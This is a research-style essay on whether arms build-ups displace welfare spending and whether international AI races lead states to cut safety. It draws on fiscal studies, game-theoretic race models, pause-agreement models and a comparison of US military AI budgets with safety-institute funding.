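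Researchers also disagree about what counts as a build-up. In their 2025 brief, Marzian and Trebesch date the start of one to when military spending as a share of GDP grows by 6.8% for two years running. A country that goes from 1% of GDP to 1.14% would qualify, and it could easily find the money without cutting welfare. The IMF staff required a rise of at least one percentage point of GDP. Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Marzian and Trebesch rule to the IMF's data in *Defense Spending*, the chapter's technical annexes, and the number of booms rose from 215 to 329. These booms were smaller on average and lasted more than twice as long. Since Bolouri and colleagues find deeper civilian cuts in larger build-ups, a definition that includes small ones will tend to make the trade-off look milder.

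The studies also differ in the countries and years they cover. Marzian and Trebesch cover mostly rich countries that could borrow, and their data begin in 1870, when most governments spent very little on welfare and had little to cut. In the IMF's sample, 88% of the booms took place in emerging and developing economies. The definition of "wartime" varies too. The IMF staff class the American build-ups that began in 1949 and 1965 as peacetime booms because the fighting was in Korea and Vietnam.

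The IMF staff note that military spending tends to rise after good years for growth and tax revenue. Governments that arm when revenue is high have less need to cut other spending, so the averages in nearly all of this work may understate how much a government would cut if it had to arm in a bad year.

Even studies of the United States alone disagree. *Guns, Butter, and Growth*, by Jeff Carter, Heather Ondercin and Glenn Palmer, tracks how military spending, social spending, growth, taxes, debt and the money supply affected one another from 1947 to 2007. Whether a trade-off appeared depended on how much leaders cared about protecting welfare, avoiding debt and keeping taxes low. Under the budget formula above, a president who rules out both borrowing and higher taxes can pay for more arms only by cutting other spending.

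Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, found that American military spending and payments to households rose together in downturns, usually funded by borrowing. By contrast, Levy and Elveren (2025), in *In Defence of Social Security Against National Security*, found that military spending held back health and education spending between 1960 and 2019. Their model, borrowed from biology, treats military spending as the predator and civilian spending as the prey, with both depending on GDP. Because it assumes that the two budgets compete for a limited resource, it is better suited to measuring the competition than to showing that it exists.

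Levy and Elveren's review of half a century of research is perhaps more useful than their model. It shows that trade-offs appear more often in countries with weak welfare systems and in less democratic ones. One study found a clear trade-off between defence and other public spending in China from 1952 to 2012. Another found that the Soviet military build-up hurt housing and consumer goods but left education and healthcare largely intact. The first claim of the common argument may therefore be truer of China than of the United States. However, China's military share has been steady since 2016, so there is little support for the claim in the period when AI became a military concern.

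### A build-up of 1.5 points of GDP

Suppose a country raises military spending from 2% to 3.5% of GDP, roughly the step from NATO's old target to the core part of its new one. The averages from Bolouri and colleagues imply the following split, in percentage points of GDP:

| Country | Borrowing | Higher taxes | Civilian cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Low debt | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
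| High debt | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The high-debt row uses their finding that heavily indebted countries cover 33% of the cost with taxes and 26% with civilian cuts, which leaves 41% for borrowing. This row may be the best guide for rich countries now, because public debt in advanced economies averages more than 100% of GDP, according to the Center for Global Development's *From Peace Dividend to Defense Buildup*. But David and colleagues found that debt made no significant difference to crowding out in Africa.

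If civilian spending is 40% of GDP, a cut of 0.27 points removes less than 1% of it, and a cut of 0.39 points removes about 1%. If civilian spending is 15% of GDP, the same cuts remove about 2% and 3%. The true figures could be higher, because the table applies an average rate to every build-up, and larger build-ups bring deeper cuts.

Borrowing also moves some of the cost into the future. A country that borrowed 0.93% of GDP every year for ten years would owe an extra 9.3% of GDP, ignoring growth. Interest at 3% would cost about 0.28% of GDP a year, about the same as the original civilian cut. These averages can't show whether taxpayers or people who rely on public services will pay for it.

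The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* describes leaders who want to spend on both arms and welfare and have shown no interest in cutting popular programmes. Jervis noted that pressing needs at home can make states readier to limit arms, but voters who don't feel the cost of a build-up for years have less reason to push their government towards a deal with its rival.

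### The American budget for 2027

The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2027 seems to fit the common argument that states put conflict before welfare. It would raise national security spending by 42%, from $1.058 trillion to $1.504 trillion, and cut other programmes by 10%, from $733 billion to $660 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations Outlook*. Education, housing, public health and foreign aid would face deep cuts.

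Even here, the $73 billion cut to other programmes would pay for only about 16% of the $446 billion increase in military spending, close to the 18% that Bolouri and colleagues found on average. As a share of American GDP in 2025, military spending would rise by about 1.4 percentage points and spending on the other programmes would fall by about 0.24 points. Most of the money would have to come from borrowing, taxes or savings elsewhere. The $733 billion also leaves out the largest parts of the American welfare state, including Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, because Congress does not set their budgets each year.

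Congress then changed both halves of the plan. The administration had asked for $1.15 trillion through the normal budget process and the other $350 billion through reconciliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* explains that reconciliation would have required Republicans to stay united through a series of party-line votes. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that by August, three of the four committees that handle defence spending had kept to about $1.1 trillion, and none had taken up the extra $350 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) found no movement on it in September either, with the midterm elections approaching.

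The House committee approved an 8% rise for defence and a cut of about 2% for other programmes, instead of the proposed 10% cut. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) objected in *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* that the House bills still slashed important public services. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a foreign affairs bill with $4.6 billion more for global health than the president had requested. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, described the bill as crucial to national security, so fear of rivals may sometimes help protect civilian spending. The committee's defence bill came to nearly $1.1 trillion, which, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*, included nearly $69 billion that the administration had first requested as one-time money outside the annual budget.

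The financial year began on 1 October without a full defence budget. CSIS had expected this in August, when both chambers were passing stopgap measures (*Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*). On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee announced another stopgap in *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). It included full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the main defence budget. The draft text, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027.

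The proposal shows what one administration wanted. Congress had enacted neither the $1.5 trillion nor the 10% cut, and its committees moved towards less military spending and more domestic spending than the president had requested. Some of this was probably delay and election-year caution, and little of it may reflect a commitment to welfare. But the claim that "states put arms before welfare" implies that a government has one set of priorities, and in this case the president and Congress disagreed.

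The Center for International Policy (2025), which campaigns for a less militarised foreign policy, argues that recent rises in American military spending have come with cuts to domestic programmes. It points out that economic insecurity last fell in 2021, when military spending also fell. But the government also passed a huge pandemic relief programme that year, funded by borrowing, and would probably have done so whatever happened to the Pentagon's budget. The budget law of July 2025 fits the Center's argument better, as it cut Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and gave the military about $150 billion. However, its tax cuts were worth trillions, so the welfare cuts did far more to offset lower taxes than to buy weapons, which is the kind of priority Carter, Ondercin and Palmer had in mind.

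### Mass armies and the welfare state

Preparing for war has sometimes led states to spend more on their citizens. Herbert Obinger, Klaus Petersen and Peter Starke collected the evidence country by country in *Warfare and Welfare* (2018), looking at the years before, during and after wars.

Before a war, a government that expects to conscript young men has reason to care about their health. Britain rejected many volunteers for the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 as unfit, and alarm at this helped bring in school meals in 1906 and medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. Japan set up a health and welfare ministry in 1938, at the army's urging, while it was fighting in China. During a war, governments need workers to keep producing and civilians to put up with hardship, so they have reason to offer something in return. Afterwards, millions of disabled veterans, widows and orphans need support,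 and governments find it hard to refuse them.

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. People were persuaded by the argument that a state that conscripted poor men to fight should, in fairness, also take more of rich men's money. The top American rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918.

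Mass war was only one route to a welfare state. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in peacetime in the 1880s, largely to draw workers away from socialism. Sweden built one of the world's most generous welfare systems after staying out of both world wars. Rivalry can also raise social spending without any fighting. Obinger and Carina Schmitt argue in *Guns and Butter?* (2011) that the Cold War did this in both blocs, because each side wanted to show that its system treated ordinary people better.

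This evidence counts against a general rule that conflict leads states to cut welfare. It is less reassuring about the future, because several of these mechanisms work only while the state needs large numbers of healthy and willing people.

### Whether AI removes the reason to spend on citizens

That worry is central to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They compare advanced AI to oil. A ruler who lives off oil revenue doesn't need a productive population to tax, and many oil states have neglected their people's education and health. Drago and Laine expect the same once AI can do most work. Companies would no longer need employees and governments would no longer need workers' taxes, so both would lose much of their reason to invest in people.

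In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because of votes and laws, but also because they could not function without people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which machines that replaced them might not do. People could lose influence without anyone seizing power, because each ministry could have sensible reasons to replace staff with AI, and competition would put states that held back at a disadvantage.

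If they are right, the evidence from the age of mass armies could be misleading, because a future great power might arm heavily without needing fit recruits or loyal factory workers. The common argument's first claim would then be truer than it has been so far.

The end of conscription offers a partial test. Scheve and Stasavage think that missiles and precision weapons made mass armies less useful, which weakened the case for heavy taxes on the rich. The timing fits in the United States, which ended the draft in 1973 and cut its top income tax rate from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. But social spending across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to more than 20% in the 2020s, even though many members stopped conscripting. Much of this money goes to pensioners, who vote but don't fight and mostly don't work.

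Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that these governments still depended on workers for their taxes, so ending the draft removed only one of two reasons to look after them. Oil states come closer to testing the tax reason, because they can rely on oil revenue instead, and their record is mixed. Equatorial Guinea has earned a fortune from oil while many of its people remain poor. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Kuwait's rulers have never depended on income tax, but they provide citizens with free healthcare and secure government jobs. The migrants who do much of the work there get far less.

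Kuwait's example suggests that rulers may pay for welfare to keep the peace even when they don't need people's labour. That motive would weaken if automated surveillance and policing made unrest easier to suppress. In Norway, welfare depends on elections and courts, and AI would have to weaken those before the economic argument could fully apply. AI might also make a state so rich that generous welfare would cost it very little, but Drago and Laine worry that it might still choose not to pay.

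For now, armies still need people. Russia has used drones partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles, according to SIPRI, while its military-related social spending has kept growing. Ukraine also relies heavily on drones, but it increased its 2025 budget twice, partly to cover rising personnel costs. In the IMF's data, military personnel numbers rose by roughly 13% within three years of the start of a typical boom. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 sets aside $202.9 billion, almost a fifth of the total, for the pay and benefits of service members and their families.

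## Working out when rivalry gives states reason to cut AI safety

While a state spends time testing an AI system, a rival may pull ahead. Economists and political scientists have modelled this trade-off to work out when the fear of losing gives a state good reason to cut safety.

### How the basic race model works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams could equally be states. Each has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

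score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.2.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

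Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both have chosen safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains 0.01 × s × e ÷ μ. It also loses 0.01 × ½, because the extra danger only matters in the half of cases where it wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

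s = μ ÷ 2e, up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and hostility e = 1, both sides choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e falls to 0.5, both take full precautions. A larger μ also makes them safer, because differences in skill then usually decide the race, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

How much safety each team chooses depends on what it knows about its rival's capability. When each of the two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of capability ÷ (1 + e), so weak teams take the most risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. If e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because taking more precautions would tempt its rival to reduce safety and overtake it.

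With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all three races, the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. This seems to count against rivals being open about their capabilities. The model doesn't cover information about how careful a rival is being, so it doesn't show that inspections revealing this would be harmful.

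### Letting luck into the race

In this model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome depend partly on luck. A number m, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead counts. A lead of 0.1 in the score gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

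Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because cutting safety then improves a state's chances more. In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Public knowledge can be safer because states that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, and when luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by doing so.

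Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results about nuclear fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb needed. American scientists began to hide their work as success began to look likely. The United States carried out the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

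A false belief about a rival can also start a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. This case shows that fear can speed up a weapons programme, but it doesn't show that the missiles were built less safely. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

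In an extension of the model, both states test the technology and either can cause the disaster. Each then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions remove only part of the danger. This version is probably closer to frontier AI, where a company that comes second still trains and releases powerful models.

### A game between two states

A simpler game shows when a prisoner's dilemma arises. Two equally capable states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

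- If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.
- If only one goes fast, it wins 90% of the time.
- A fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.3, and a careful winner with probability 0.05.
- As before, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e.

If a state goes fast while its rival is careful, it wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and its rival wins safely with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The fast state's expected payoff is therefore 0.63 + 0.095 × (1 − e), or 0.725 − 0.095e. The same method gives the other payoffs:

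| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.725 − 0.63e |
| Fast | 0.725 − 0.095e | 0.7 − 0.35e |

Against a fast rival, going fast is better when 0.7 − 0.35e > 0.725 − 0.63e, which is true when e is above 0.025 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.09. Against a careful rival, going fast is better when 0.725 − 0.095e > 0.95 − 0.475e, which is true when e is above 0.225 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.59.

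Below 0.09, each state does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. Between 0.09 and 0.59, the states face an assurance problem, in which each wants to be careful if the other will be. Above 0.59, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each goes fast whatever the other does. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful and 30% if both go fast.

Across the range from 0.09 to 0.59, the confidence a state needs in its rival varies widely. At e = 0.2, a state should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will be. That threshold rises to 54% at e = 0.4 and 89% at e = 0.55. Friendly talks might be enough at e = 0.2, but at e = 0.55 a state would want strong evidence that its rival will be careful.

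Changing the inputs moves both thresholds:

| Change to the game | Care is always best below | Prisoner's dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Fast winner's disaster risk is 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Fast winner's disaster risk is 0.5 | 0.23 | never |
| Lone fast mover wins 70%, not 90% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Restraint is easier when the shared danger is greater or the reward for speed is smaller. If the only state to move fast won just 60% of the time, taking care would be the best choice at every level of hostility up to 1.

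A leader's hostility on the game's scale also depends on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be. Take a leader who values winning at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −1. That leader's hostility, e, is 0.5. If the leader expects the disaster to be human extinction and values it at −9, e falls to 0.1. Leaders who hate losing can therefore still have good reason to be careful, as long as they believe a disaster would be far worse.

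*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches a prisoner's dilemma without any of these thresholds. In its formula, a state that adds a unit of capability gains a unit of security, however much its rival's capability hurts it. The rivalry coefficient ψ, which measures that harm, therefore has no effect on whether a state races, only on whether racing leaves both states less secure. If both add a unit, the security of each changes by 1 − ψ, which is a loss only when ψ is above 1. If ψ is below 1, both become more secure, and there is no dilemma unless they also care about something else, such as accidents.

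Adding accidents to the formula brings back a threshold. Suppose every extra unit of capability, whoever builds it, reduces each state's payoff by d because of accident risk. A state that adds a unit now gains 1 − d, so it has no reason to race if d is more than 1.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Suppose researchers find a way to halve the danger of going fast, from 0.3 to 0.15. In the game above, the prisoner's dilemma then begins at e = 0.24 instead of 0.59. Two states with e = 0.4 could previously trust each other to be careful, with a 5% chance of disaster. Now each is better off going fast whatever the other does, so the safety advance has tripled the chance of disaster to 15%.

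Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find this effect in a more detailed model and call it risk compensation. In the model, states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Making the powerful version safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have held back.

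The effect is dangerous mainly when states are already holding back. If two states have e = 0.8 in the game above, they go fast both before and after the safety advance, and the chance of disaster falls from 30% to 15%. Bitter rivals who are already racing therefore risk little by sharing safety methods. Sharing a partial fix is riskier for states whose caution depends on fear of the technology, though a large enough advance would still help them. If researchers cut the danger of going fast below 5%, even a full race would be safer than mutual care was before the advance.

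Models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions as its rival gets closer. Stafford and colleagues find that a gap can also be dangerous, because a hostile state that is behind, but not hopelessly behind, may gamble on a technology it barely understands when it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may take fewer risks. When hostility is moderate, or the weaker state is too far behind to have much chance, that state holds back and a close race is more dangerous.

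*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal ability that choose between racing and pausing. Racing is the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a disaster. With a wider gap, the leader may pause because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races to overtake it. An American lead over China could therefore make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing, so a lead alone doesn't make the race safe.

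### Races that last for years

States can usually see some of what a rival is doing and respond, but a model with a single choice between careful and fast leaves this out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research. They compare racing with pacing, in which the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are when it is in between.

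This matches the two-state game, where greater danger turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the companies in their model care only about profit.

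Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could sustain a pause. The weaker country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader pauses, fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore keep its lead through a short pause by itself, but not through a long one.

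If both stop, neither falls behind, but each could cheat in secret. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that began later could move faster. After two years, the weaker country could catch up in under six months. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Such a pause would therefore have to produce useful safety research fairly quickly, or monitoring would have to get cheaper.

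Another of his papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. It estimates that three racing companies would go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Raising the share of computing power each company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, with no limit on speed, would cut the chance only to 53.6%.

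The 75% figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the comparison between them is more useful because it suggests that extra safety spending may not make up for lost time.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government has more reason to fear the race the more strongly it believes that winning would bring dominance. If the dominance doctrine is true, a rival that is about to lose has strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before the balance of power shifts, which is the commitment problem again. A system that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would also be extremely dangerous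 if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them little time to prevent that.

As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, the argument treats the race as a problem of trust, so mutual restraint is in each state's own interest. For people who doubt that premise, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that states have less to gain from racing if winning would not let them dominate the losers.

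Rendall and colleagues give reasons to take the danger of war seriously. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two rival governments could each believe they were stronger. Governments might also fire early in a crisis if they feared that AI would soon be able to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Even if he is right, a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous.

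However, the argument shows that both states would be better off if neither raced, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, but not that a state should hold back while its rival races. With e = 0.8 in the two-state game, each state gets 0.57 if both are careful and 0.42 if both go fast, but a careful state with a fast rival gets 0.22.

How far the argument succeeds depends on the size of the danger. At e = 0.8, going fast is best whatever the rival does if the fast winner's disaster risk is below about 39%. Between 39% and 77%, a state should be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Above 77%, it should be careful even if its rival is racing. Racing is self-defeating in the strongest sense only above 77%. Between 39% and 77%, it is a mistake that the two states can avoid only together, so assurance or inspection would help them a great deal.

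*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it finds that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals rush to deploy AI. In its model, a nation that expects certain doom if it moves second prefers the slim chance of survival it gets by moving first, so greater danger doesn't encourage it to wait. The two results therefore depend on different beliefs about what would happen to a state that held back.

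Leaders who want to race may reject the claim that racing is dangerous. Amadori and colleagues explain that believers in the dominance doctrine expect the people who build superintelligence to keep control of it. Such a leader sees a low risk and a huge prize, the conditions under which the models predict a race. Evidence about whether developers can control very capable systems might change that leader's mind, but proof that everyone would be better off with a treaty probably would not.

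### How people behave in race games

Models assume that players calculate well, but real decision-makers may not. Simulated races are one way to study how people behave. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the game's facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races developed between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Company races were especially likely when governments left companies alone and ignored the risks. Players running governments tended to focus on competing with China, while those running companies focused on rapid development.

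These games show how a race could start without anyone planning it, but not how likely one is, because the designers chose the rules and the rewards for getting ahead. The account also relies on what facilitators noticed, and no comparison group played the same game without a foreign rival.

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control. In the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent had made one, as people would in an assurance problem. But unlike in the models, an unsafe move raised only the player's own risk of a setback, so a careful player could hope that a reckless opponent would fail. In a race that could end in a shared disaster, the opponent's failure would hurt the careful player too. The experiment may therefore make caution look more attractive than it would be in a race between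 states.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. Researchers studying how leaders might behave therefore can't safely substitute language models for human players.

Survey experiments can test whether talk of a race changes public support for restraint. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read a patriotic message, a warning about the risk of war or an appeal to common humanity. The messages mostly made little difference, but the warning about war reduced support for spending more on military AI. Many respondents wanted the United States both to invest more and to cooperate with China, so they didn't see rivalry as ruling out cooperation.

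That experiment measured views on military spending and cooperation, not safety rules. Everyone in it also read about the arms race, so it can't show how people would have answered otherwise. A better design would be to tell only one of two random groups that China was racing ahead, then ask both whether companies should have to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Ordinary polls don't show how rivalry affects support for safety rules. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but some of those people might change their minds if they thought China would build it first.

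Even a perfect experiment on individuals would be limited evidence about governments. A president has advisers, intelligence reports and months to decide, but must also deal with allies, companies and a legislature. These conditions can correct a hasty reaction or make it worse, so experiments are most useful for suggesting what to look for in records of real decisions.

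## Measuring whether military AI displaces safety work

For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI. The administration requested $28 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body. That request would more than double CAISI's budget. These figures alone don't show whether military spending reduces safety funding, because we would also need to know what safety work would have received if the military had asked for less.

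### How to test for displacement

The quantity to estimate is a difference:

displacement = safety funding without the military build-up − actual safety funding

Nobody can observe how much funding safety work would have received without a military build-up, so researchers have to infer it from similar programmes. Suppose a testing institute's budget grows from $10 million to $12 million while military AI spending soars. If the budgets of comparable civilian research bodies grew by half, the institute's might have reached $15 million, so the build-up may have cost it $3 million. If their budgets shrank, the institute did better than its peers.

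A fair test has four steps:

- Choose budget lines with similar contents. Money for drones pays for airframes and batteries, so it is a poor match for money spent testing software.
- Use one currency and one financial year, and don't compare one side's request with the other side's enacted budget.
- Ask what else the money could have bought. Military AI may be taking money from fighter jets.
- Check the timing. Safety work should fall, or grow more slowly, after military work rises, and by more than it does where there was no military surge.

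The same steps apply to people and research, with researchers or papers in place of dollars.

### What the Pentagon wants to spend

The $58.5 billion appears in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* from the Department of War, the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense. It would pay for supercomputers, data systems, commercial chatbots for military staff and the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions. According to MeriTalk, the total also covers joint command and control, and includes $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build the military's own AI infrastructure.

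An enacted figure for 2026 is harder to find. The military news site Defence Blog reports that the infrastructure programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026. It puts the 2027 request at $4.2 billion, but that figure covers only the procurement budget and leaves out more than nine-tenths of the $46 billion programme. Most of the $46 billion is presumably filed under research.

The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) counts drones and other autonomous systems separately, listing $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Executive Gov describes the combined amount as triple the 2026 level, which implies roughly $25 billion in 2026. But Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that the Pentagon requested only $13.4 billion for autonomy that year,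 the first time it had shown autonomy as its own category. The two 2026 figures probably differ partly because the newer one includes weapons for shooting drones down.

The fastest growth is in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that buys and tests drones. Its budget is $225.9 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much (DroneXL, 2026). The request may include little money for new AI. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said all the money for drones and drone defences was going into existing systems and technologies.

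Congress is unlikely to approve the full amount. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places $102.5 billion for drones and AI, including the whole $46 billion for infrastructure, in the $350 billion package the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's defence bill absorbed part of the package and gave priority to drones, among other things. A planned Autonomous Warfare Command also depends on the package for its start-up money, according to Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026).

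### What safety institutes receive

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million for 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress had told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding.

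Britain's AI Security Institute has put its own government funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is eight times CAISI's 2026 budget, although Britain's military spending in 2025 was less than a tenth of America's, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Britain's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for digital systems, including a network linking sensors to weapons. That is about 15 times the institute's annual funding, a far smaller ratio than the American one.

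The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is part of a larger European Commission department, so there is no single figure for its cost. It has more than 125 staff, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help with assessing risks such as loss of control. Many of its staff work on innovation or on other parts of the AI law, so even a full budget figure would overstate its spending on safety.

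China does not publish a budget for either military AI or AI safety. The best-known estimate of its military AI spending comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. That figure is old and leaves out secret purchases. China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations, so its costs are spread across their budgets.

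### How much the ratio depends on definitions

The American requests for 2027 allow a comparison within one country and year. The result depends heavily on what counts as military AI:

| Military spending counted | Amount | Multiple of CAISI's $28 million |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI total | $58.5 billion | 2,100 |
| The same, with infrastructure spread over five years | $21.7 billion | 780 |
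| The same, without infrastructure | $12.5 billion | 450 |
| The AI total plus drones and other autonomous systems | $132.7 billion | 4,700 |

The five-year period is an assumption, and the last row may count some systems twice. The denominator is also debatable, because CAISI does some work that has little to do with safety, and the table leaves out safety research by universities, companies and other parts of NIST.

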